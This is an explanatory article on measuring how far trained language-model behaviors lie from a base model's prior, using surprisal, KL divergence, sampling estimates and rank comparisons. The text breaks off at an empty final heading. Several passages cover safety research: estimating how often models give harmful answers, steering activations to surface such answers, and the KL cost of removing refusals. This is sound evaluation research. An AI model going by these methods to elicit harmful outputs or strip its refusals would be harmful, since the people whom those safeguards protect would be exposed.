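# Measuring how far each trained behavior lies from a base model's prior

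## Base models, priors and what distance means

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers pretrain it by running a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. Most models that people use are then trained further to answer questions, decline some requests and keep to a certain tone. The pretrained model already gives some probability to answering, to declining and to every tone, and the later training raises some of those probabilities and lowers others. Researchers can measure how far a behavior lies from that starting point in several ways, which do not always agree. AI safety researchers care about this distance because it may bear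 on how much training a behavior needs and how well it persists afterwards.

### From predictor to assistant

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the pretraining loss as the negative log of the probability the model gives to the true next token, averaged over the training text. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Standard models never output a probability of exactly zero, so every response, however odd, has a nonzero probability, though it may be tiny. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

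A base model has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It does little besides continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, gives the example of a base model that continues a quiz question with another question, because quiz questions often appear in lists. The answer was also a possible continuation, but a less likely one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on different text. People or another model write responses to a set of prompts in advance, and training raises the probability of those responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses responses that the model generates itself. A program, a person or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the responses come from the current model (on-policy training), RL can't reward a response that the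 model never produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Both methods can alter every weight in the network. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter needs fewer computing resources. The original weights stay fixed, and training fits pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to those weights. Even a small adapter can have a large effect on the model's behavior. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied an image generator that RL had changed only through such an adapter. The prompts specified the position of one object relative to another. When a person checked eight pictures per prompt from the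 original model, at least one was correct for 52% of the prompts. A single picture from the adapted model was correct for 92%.

### A behavior as a set of responses

Measuring a behavior's prior probability requires a fixed set of prompts and, for each prompt, the set A of responses that show the behavior. The prior probability p is the total probability that the reference model, the checkpoint we measure from, gives to the responses in A, averaged over the prompts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines alignment this way. It defines a set of aligned prompt-response pairs, uses a judge model to decide which responses belong, and scores a model by the probability that its response falls in the set.

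Priors vary enormously, even for trivial behaviors. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from the small chat model Qwen3.5-0.8B. About 10% of responses to a question about the Tokyo Skytree's mascot contained a Chinese character, while about 24 in a million responses to a question about what "get sandbagged" means mentioned a goblin. A prior probability also means little unless the prompt is specified, because the same behavior can be much more likely on one prompt than on another. The model mentioned ChatGPT in 0.37% of responses to a request for an AI-made video of a speech and in 0.001% of responses to a request for a story about a wrestling match, a difference of a factor of about 360.

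### Surprisal and KL divergence

The surprisal of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An outcome with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, and one with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add.

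KL divergence is an average of differences in surprisal. Suppose a reference model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 10% of the time, and a trained model does so half the time. Take answers from the trained model, and ask how much more surprising they are under the reference than under the trained model itself:

KL(trained || reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats

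Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.37 nats, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, and one has to state the direction. The RL penalty uses KL(trained || reference), which averages over the trained model's responses.

### The least a behavior requires

On a given prompt, the reference model shows the behavior with probability p, and the trained model must show it with a higher probability q. Many models would meet this requirement, and the useful quantity is the distance from the reference model to the closest of them.

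For a response y inside A, the trained model's probability is q times the probability of y among its responses in A, and the reference's probability is p times the corresponding share. The log-ratio of the two therefore splits into ln(q/p) plus a part that concerns only the shares within A. The same split works outside A, with 1−q and 1−p. Averaging over the trained model's responses gives

KL(trained || reference) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q × D_in + (1−q) × D_out

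Here D_in is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions among responses in A, and D_out is the same thing for the responses outside. Neither can be negative, and each is zero only when the shares agree exactly. The other two terms depend on nothing except p and q. So

minimum KL = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

and exactly one model attains it. That model multiplies the reference probability of every response in A by q/p and of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). If one refusal was twice as likely as another before, it still is. The ideal trained model has no new responses, only new weights on the old ones.

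The result is older than language models. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2003) treats it as well known that when the parts of a partition get new probabilities, the distribution closest to the original rescales each part and keeps the proportions inside it, a rule called Jeffrey conditioning. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for language models under a pass-or-fail reward. In theory, this reweighted model is the target of RL with a KL penalty. Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that at the optimum of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by one factor for rewarded responses and by another for the rest.

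For a target of q = 0.95, the minimum KL divergence from p = 0.01 is 0.95 × ln(95) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.99) = 4.33 − 0.15, or about 4.18 nats. From p = 0.000001, it is about 12.9 nats.

| Prior p | Factor on responses in A | Minimum KL for q = 0.95 (nats) | Limit as q approaches 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 1.99 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 4.18 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 9,500 | 8.55 | 9.21 |
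| 0.000001 | 950,000 | 12.93 | 13.82 |

A behavior ten thousand times rarer requires about three times as many nats. The number of nats grows with the logarithm of rarity, with each further factor of ten adding roughly 2.2. The limit in the last column is the behavior's surprisal, −ln p.

A rise from 1% to 95% on a benchmark that takes one answer per question doesn't by itself show that training created a new skill. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, the behavior may already have been in the low-probability tail of the base model, which can be checked by giving the base model many more attempts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives similar evidence at the level of single tokens. At the positions where an RL-trained model and its base differed most, the RL model's top token had a base probability below 0.01 only about 5% of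 the time, even though the training method, DAPO, has no KL penalty. Modest shifts do accumulate, though. If the trained model always takes a branch that the base model took one time in five, twenty such forks add up to 20 × ln 5, or about 32 nats.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Over several prompts, KL is the average of the per-prompt values, and averaging the priors first underestimates it. Raising the probability of mentioning ChatGPT to 95% on both prompts above would require at least 5.1 nats for the speech video and 10.7 for the wrestling story, a mean of 7.9. Plugging the mean prior into the formula gives 5.8.

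### How far a run actually goes

The minimum KL depends only on the behavior, the prompts, the target rate and the reference model. The actual KL, measured between a particular trained model and its reference, also includes everything else the training run changed. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) state that, for any model that meets the required rate, the actual KL exactly equals the minimum KL plus the KL divergence from the trained model to the ideal reweighted one. D_in and D_out make up this surplus over the minimum.

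A change in how a model words a behavior can add far more KL than a change in how often the behavior occurs. Suppose a chat model already declines a certain request 90% of the time, in many different wordings. Raising that rate to 95% requires a KL of only 0.017 nats. But suppose every training example declines with the same stock sentence, which had a surprisal of 30 nats under the original model, and the trained model ends up giving that sentence 95% of the time and otherwise complying as before. The actual KL is then about 28.4 nats, almost all of it from the change in wording.

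Dymetman gives a smaller example, a toy model with five possible outputs whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are valid, so the prior probability of a valid output is 0.5, and a model that is always valid must lie at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats from the prior. The model at that minimum keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. A model that always gives the first output is also perfectly valid, but it lies −ln 0.10 = 2.30 nats away. A pass-or-fail reward without a KL penalty cannot distinguish between these two models. In practice the collapsed model may be easier to reach, because a network can memorize one good answer more easily than it can keep all of them in their original proportions. In a second toy model, with 27 possible sequences of which nine are valid, Dymetman weakened the KL penalty until the model put 99.6% of its probability on a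 single sequence.

Methods designed to preserve the old proportions also distort them. Xun and colleagues measured D_in for several such methods on the task of sampling profane answers to the sandbagging question. For this task p was about 0.00006, so the minimum KL is at most 9.8 nats. Fine-tuning on genuine examples took 3.7 million model calls and still left a D_in of 4.3 nats. The best of a set of automatically written system prompts left 25.2 nats, more than twice the most that the behavior itself could require. The responses were at most 50 tokens long, and the gap tends to grow with length.

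So a large actual KL is poor evidence that a behavior was far from the base model's prior, but a small one is good evidence that it was near, at least on the prompts measured. This is because no run can reach the target rate with a KL below the minimum.

### Cost, brittleness and reversibility

People who say that distant behaviors are "harder" or "shallower" may mean any of several things, and each needs its own experiment.

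The training needed to instill a behavior is the number of examples, optimization steps or sampled responses it takes to bring the behavior to a fixed rate, say 95%. The claim to test is that this number rises with the minimum KL when the training method stays the same. Brittleness is how much of a behavior the model loses, without further training, under new prompts, pressure from a user or small random changes to the weights. The claim is that, among behaviors trained to the same rate, those that started further from the base model's prior are more brittle. Reversibility is how easily further training removes a behavior, and the claim is that distant behaviors take less training to remove. Ji and colleagues define a strong version, inverse alignment, in which a dataset much smaller than the one that aligned the model brings it back to within a chosen tolerance of where it began.

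The answers can differ because each depends on something that p and q leave out. The amount of training a behavior takes, for example, also depends on the learning signal. Clay and colleagues used RL to make models produce an exact movie quotation. When they rewarded only the full quotation, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to just 10%. The minimum KL needed to reach a 95% target differs by only about two nats between the two starting points. When they gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%, although the model, the quotation and the minimum KL were unchanged. The number of samples needed also grows much faster than the distance in nats. Getting one example by chance takes about 1/p draws, so lowering p from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the number of draws from a hundred to a million, while the distance in nats only triples.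 Writing the examples by hand avoids this sampling.

Brittleness depends largely on how a model behaves on prompts that the measurement didn't cover. Two models can have the same KL on the training prompts and behave differently on a rephrased request. Reversibility depends on the shape of the trained distribution and on the model's training history. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, a model whose responses cluster on a few wordings rebounds faster under later training than one with varied responses, even when both show the behavior at the same rate. They also found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had first learned it. A behavior can therefore be easy to remove from a model's outputs and still leave a trace that the measured rate does not show.

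### Which model to measure from

Every figure so far is relative to a reference model, and choosing the base model or the chat model as that reference can reverse a result. In an invented example, a base model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the chat model made from it refuses 90% of the time. Raising refusals to 95% requires 4.18 nats from the base model and 0.017 from the chat model. Now suppose someone wants to remove the refusals so that the model complies at least 95% of the time. This requires 1.99 nats from the chat model but none from the base model, which already complies 99% of the time. Removing the refusals therefore moves the model away from the chat model and back toward the base model.

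Most published KL figures for RL measure divergence from the SFT model rather than the base model because, as Clay and colleagues note, the penalty typically uses the SFT model as its reference. These figures therefore omit whatever SFT did. Adding the divergences for SFT and RL would not give the total, since KL divergences along a path do not sum to the divergence between its ends.

Distance from a base model is also hard to measure because small changes to the prompt can change the model's behavior a lot. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the response with a short cue produces much of the reasoning improvement that 300 steps of RL produced. The KL divergence between the RL-trained models and their bases was also largest at the start of the response and fell sharply after that. Whether reasoning counts as near to or far from such a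 model's prior therefore depends on whether the cue is treated as part of the prompt.

The label "base" has also become less definite. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and assistant training. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning, treats midtraining as part of pretraining, so a model that has been through it still counts as a base model. But *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining for coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next as hundreds of billions of tokens of long-context and agentic data. This data includes records of models using tools, which ordinary pretraining text almost entirely lacks. Tool use may therefore be far from the model's prior before midtraining and common after it.

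## How likely a behavior was before training

Measuring how far a behavior lies from a base model's prior mostly means estimating p, the behavior's probability before training. A few hundred samples are enough for a behavior that the model shows one time in ten. Estimating p is harder when the behavior is rare or can be worded in thousands of ways.

### Sampling and judging responses

The direct method is to draw n responses to a prompt from the reference model and have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) mark those that show the behavior. The share marked estimates p. The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, has to be 1, because any other value changes the distribution being sampled.

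If a behavior appears in a response with probability p = 0.001, a thousand responses have a 37% chance of containing no instance. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3/p responses, or 3,000. Estimating p to within about 10% takes around 100/p, or 100,000. Distance, measured as surprisal (−ln p), can be estimated usefully with fewer responses because it depends on the logarithm of p. A 10% error in p changes the surprisal by only about 0.1 nats, and 4/p responses keep the typical error near half a nat. When no instance turns up in n responses, p is probably below 3/n. Ten thousand responses without an instance therefore put the surprisal above about 8.1 nats but give no upper bound. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

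Small samples can badly mislead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always taking its most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% got at least one. (The reference here is a chat model, so these figures show how much compliance safety training left behind, not how much the base model had.)

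Such counts depend heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" response to 63% of the requests, even from a model that never gave any. The estimate usually can't fall much below the judge's false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, a behavior with a true p of 0.0001 seems to have a p of about 0.01, and its estimated surprisal is 4.6 nats instead of 9.2. For rare behaviors, correcting this takes little work, since a person has to reread only the flagged responses.

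Judges built for chat models may not work on base models. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose responses averaged 433 tokens, with the chat version, whose responses averaged 31. A rule-based refusal detector was uninformative on the base model's text, so the study had to use a model as the judge instead. But model judges have their own biases. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used GPT-4o to compare two models' answers to grade-school math problems. GPT-4o preferred the chattier model 84.4% of the time, although that model got 14.7% of the problems right and the other got 46.5%.

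Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed, using importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that made harmful responses more common, and sampled from this altered model. They then weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a response that the vector made 1,000 times more likely counted as a thousandth of a response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Across their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It can miss part of p if the altered model almost never produces some wording that the original model uses.

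### Scoring a written response

A researcher can write a response that shows the behavior and compute the log-probability the model assigns to it, instead of waiting for the model to produce the behavior. This takes one pass through the model and can measure probabilities as small as 10⁻³⁰, which are too small to estimate by sampling in practice. Researchers can use this method to test, for example, whether a claim's prior log-probability predicts how well training can implant it.

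However, the score is for a single response, while p is the total probability of all responses that show the behavior. The surprisal of one such response is therefore only an upper limit on the surprisal of the behavior, and often a very loose one. Suppose a model declines a request half the time, with that probability split evenly among a million wordings. Each wording has a surprisal of 14.5 nats, but declining has a surprisal of only 0.69 nats.

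Every extra token adds surprisal, so a long, polite refusal looks further from the base model's prior than a short one. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer a log-probability and can't be used in the formula for the minimum KL.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer compete for a model's probability. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed answer is "whirlpool bath", it can then receive less probability than "puddle", a wrong answer. The paper's correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", which removes the penalty for unusual wording. On one science quiz, this raised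 the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage, it scored 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for simple length normalization. The correction also measures how much the prompt raises an answer's probability, rather than how probable the answer is, and a behavior can be very rare even if the prompt makes it a hundred times more likely.

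Scoring only the words that matter is a compromise that takes less compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model would explain how to make a dangerous chemical. It scores one fixed sentence of instructions, then only the key ingredient within that sentence, and in a smaller experiment it samples full responses and searches them for the ingredient. The fixed-sentence score misses every paraphrase. The keyword score is higher, but it takes the words before the keyword as given, so it doesn't include the probability that the model would write them.

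### Comparing fixed answers

Listing the possible answers in the prompt nearly eliminates the wording problem. The researcher takes the model's probabilities for, say, "A" and "B" and divides each by their sum. This gives each answer a share between 0 and 1 without sampling or a judge.

Dividing by the answers' total probability can hide how unlikely the model was to give any of them. Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 0.004 and "B" 0.001, and puts the other 99.5% on text that doesn't answer the question. The normalized figure for "A" is 80%. This is a real risk with base models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) varied the prompts for 120 pairs of base and tuned models, and found that the base models put about 90% of their probability on the answer tokens when the prompt had a structured ending that only needed completing, but less than 10%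 when the ending was looser.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a check for multiple-choice tests. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, reassigning it to the listed options cannot change which one is most likely. It can still change the options' probabilities, which matter more than the top answer for measuring distance. Even reliable probabilities only describe how a model chooses between lettered options. A model that picks the power-seeking option on a quiz may not seek power in an open-ended task. Jones and colleagues give this caveat about their own multiple-choice tests.

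### Extrapolating from the tail

Some behaviors never appear in testing but do appear once millions of people use the model. Jones and colleagues forecast these behaviors from the test prompts most likely to produce them. They estimate the behavior's probability, p, for each of, for example, 1,000 prompts and keep the ten highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that the lowest surprisal, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of prompts tried. Plotting −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts then gives a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of prompts.

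For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts has a surprisal of 16 nats and the best of 1,000 has 8. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the surprisal, so the forecast is 4 nats for the best of 10,000 and 2 nats for the best of 100,000. The probability of the behavior rises from about one in nine million for the best of 100 prompts to about one in seven for the best of 100,000.

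Jones and colleagues used two Claude models and their base models to check forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts against the true maximum probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. This is decent for such a long extrapolation, but an error of that size is 2.3 nats. Each forecast is fitted to ten values and assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. It also estimates the probability on the most favorable prompt, which can be far above the average p used to calculate the minimum KL for a typical prompt.

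*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, estimating the chance that a random input makes a chosen token the model's top choice when that chance is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, eight steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁸ without sampling anything rarer than one in ten.

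### Turning a base model into an assistant by prompting

In tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a harmful request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Framing also affects base models, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In the OLMo comparison above, a pilot with only 20 test items, the base model refused about 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described a safety evaluation than when it described real deployment. Later training raised the refusal rate by 33.6 points under the evaluation framing and 18.6 points under the deployment framing.

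The largest shifts come from example dialogues. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put a short set of instructions and three question-and-answer pairs before the user's question, without changing the weights. The sample answers acknowledged the question, went through the details in a list and ended with a summary. With this prompt, called URIAL, base models of the time matched or beat some of their tuned versions on the paper's own benchmark.

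In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether a prompted base model could reproduce a tuned model's answers. They sampled five answers from the base version of Llama 2 and measured the word overlap between the closest one and an answer from the chat version. On one set of open-ended questions the overlap was 0.33, while two answers from the chat model overlapped by 0.34 on average. On a second set the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. But this compares the best of five answers with an average, and the most successful prompt included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. The result shows that the base model can write such answers once it has the gist, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would arrive at the gist by itself.

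The gap between prompted base models and tuned models was larger on harder tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the URIAL prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a model grades out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn, against 8.96 for the tuned version, and 5.04 on the second turn, against 9.03. Some of the second-turn gap arose because all the examples in the prompt had only one turn. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. A good part of the prompt's apparent success came from the decoding settings. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them.

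Newer base models show the same limit. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) adapted SmolLM3 and Olmo3 to math, translation and instruction following. Prompting produced modest gains, and fine-tuning on a small set of examples produced larger ones.

### Which probability is the behavior's distance?

In an invented example, a base model shows some assistant-like behavior with probability 0.001 on a bare prompt and 0.3 when three example dialogues come first.

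| Prompt | Prior p | Surprisal (nats) | Minimum KL for q = 0.95 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.36 |
| After three dialogues | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

Both rows are correct, but the behavior's distance is the figure from the row whose prompts match those on which the trained model has to show the behavior. Training has to supply 6.36 nats if users will type bare requests, but only 0.96 nats if the developer will always put the three dialogues before each request.

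The second row is still useful because it suggests what makes up the distance. A bare prompt could belong to many kinds of document. Suppose the base model continues it as an assistant dialogue one time in 300, shows the behavior in 30% of those continuations, and never shows it otherwise. Then p is 0.3/300, or 0.001. Of the 6.91 nats of surprisal, 5.70 come from the kind of document and only 1.20 from the behavior itself. Training the model only to treat every prompt as the start of an assistant dialogue would raise the behavior's probability to 30% without any examples of it, and would also make other assistant behaviors more likely. The same training would not raise the probability of a behavior with p = 0.001 under both prompts. The two behaviors would have the same minimum KL on bare prompts, but the first would probably take less training.

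This reading only works if the examples don't contain the behavior. The URIAL prompt includes a refusal to help with torturing a friend, so the refusal rate it produces partly reflects copying. In the extreme case, a prompt can include a text and ask the model to repeat it, which gives nearly any behavior a p close to 1. A fair comparison between behaviors uses one fixed set of examples that contains none of the behaviors under study.

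### Token ranks before and after tuning

Lin and colleagues' second line of evidence came from a method that became a common way to compare base and tuned models. They had the chat version of Llama 2 write a response, always taking its top token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and came disproportionately early in the response.

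These percentages make the two models look closer than they are. The base model predicts each token from the chat model's response so far, and after "I'm sorry, but I" even a base model will probably continue with a refusal. A small share of unlikely tokens can also make the whole response much less likely. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, which at a base probability of 1% each would add 74 nats to the response's negative log probability.

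RL training on math changes even fewer ranks. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found that the top token changed at 1% to 4% of positions, and that the new top token had usually ranked second in the base model. Their table shows that it came from outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although they report no such cases in the text. They then replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two differed, and recovered the RL model's accuracy exactly. This result was almost certain, because both models always took their top token, so swapping every difference reproduces the RL model's text. Their control, in which random substitutes at the same positions gave no improvement, is better evidence.

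Changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* reversed the swap on a model trained with DAPO, restoring the base model's choices at about 10% of positions. Accuracy on a math competition fell from 44.8% to below 8.5%, roughly the base model's level. The small share of changed tokens is partly specific to RL. Both this study and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that SFT shifted many more positions.

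### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 in a paper called LIMA. The hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues' main evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples turned a base model into a good assistant. The hypothesis implies that good answers already have a substantial p once the format is right.

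The best recent evidence in favor comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who made the claim measurable. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to the model's weights and must reach a given score on a task. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights. On grade-school math, the unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took the largest Olmo3 model to 72.2%. So little information can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must have come from pretraining. (Program length is a one-time cost for the whole task, unlike KL, which counts nats per response.)

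RL on math can also reinforce correct answers that the base model already gives some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but that the RL-trained version got right. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 sampled attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

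The main evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis is that performance keeps improving long after the model has learned the right format. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of several thousand. Llama-3-8B got 14.7% of math problems right after training on the LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on the same number of math examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must specify a performance level, since a short program can reach a good score but the best score may require a much longer one. With that qualification, the hypothesis is consistent with these results but claims less than it did originally.

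A behavior that training created from nothing would be a stronger objection. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a chat model to answer questions by searching, including questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. On 100 of these two-search questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence for a new ability, because a model with a 3% chance per attempt fails 64 times in a row about one time in seven. The same comparison on a control set of math problems, which the training hadn't covered, also showed changes in both directions, with three problems gained and three lost.

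When a model never solves a problem, RL has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding a teacher's guidance on a few such problems. This improved the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than plain RL did. The new reasoning came from outside the model, which fits the view that RL alone reinforces what p already contains.

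The hypothesis therefore holds up well for format and tone but less well for skills. The base model's low-probability outputs include many correct answers, but getting them reliably can take a lot of training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split in a small OLMo model, where a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer and RL improved the reasoning. Most of this evidence concerns helpfulness and math. Refusals and warnings were among the tokens that shifted most in Lin and colleagues' data, so safety behavior may lie further from the base model's prior than the overall percentages suggest.

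## KL divergence between the trained model and the base model

A prior probability describes how likely one behavior is before training. Researchers usually measure how much training changed a model's outputs overall by computing the KL divergence between the trained model and its reference model. Many RL methods also use this quantity during training to limit how far the model moves from the reference.

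### The two directions

KL(trained || reference), often called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses. It is large when the trained model often generates responses that the reference model would almost never generate. Forward KL, or KL(reference || trained), averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it is large when the trained model now almost never generates responses that the reference model often generates.

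The table gives the least KL that three changes in a behavior's rate require in each direction.

| Change in the behavior's rate | KL(trained \|\| reference), nats | KL(reference \|\| trained), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 95% | 4.18 | 2.91 |
| 0.0001% to 95% | 12.93 | 3.00 |
| 1% to 99.9999% | 4.61 | 13.62 |

Reverse KL depends mainly on how rare the behavior was before training, so it is the better measure of how far the behavior lay from the reference model's prior. Forward KL is better suited to measuring what a model has lost, because it depends mainly on how completely training eliminates the alternatives. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) uses forward KL to predict forgetting.

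The same distinction separates SFT from RL with a KL penalty, with a training target in place of the reference model. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training shows that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL from the training data to the model. The loss is very high if the model gives almost no probability to any example, so the model has to give some probability to all of them. RL with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL, which penalizes only responses that the model actually writes, so the model can concentrate its probability on a few good responses and ignore the rest.

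### From tokens to whole responses

Like surprisal, the KL for whole responses is a sum over tokens:

KL(trained || reference) = Σₜ E[ KL(trained's next-token distribution || reference's next-token distribution) ]

At each position t, both models condition on the same prompt and the same partial response, and E averages over partial responses sampled from the trained model. Running both models on text from another source also gives a KL at each position, but those values don't add up to the KL between the models.

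The KL divergence for a whole response is summed over its tokens, so it tends to grow with the response's length. A shift of 0.02 nats per token is hard to notice, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, more than it takes to raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to 95%. Some papers report the total and others report the average per token, and the two can differ by a factor of hundreds.

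Researchers can't sum over every possible response, so they sample responses from the trained model and average a function of the log-ratio, ln(trained/reference). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the usual choices. The simplest, k1, is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased, so its average approaches the true KL over many samples, but individual values can be negative. Half the squared log-ratio, k2, is never negative but is biased. The third, k3, is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference probability divided by the trained one. It is unbiased and never negative, and it is usually less noisy than k1 when the two models are close.

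When the models are far apart, k3 can be very inaccurate. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the trained model gives the first 99.99% of the time. The true KL is 0.692 nats. About 90% of 1,000-answer samples from the trained model don't include the second answer, and k3 then gives 0.193. If the second answer appears once, k3 gives 5.18. The k1 estimates in these two cases are 0.693 and 0.684.

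Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this problem in a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive movie reviews. They measured its KL from the version before that training, using 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The k3 estimate was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model would have found very likely. Their own estimator computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token. It gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. This takes little extra computation because both models already compute a probability for every possible next token.

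### The prompts are part of the measurement

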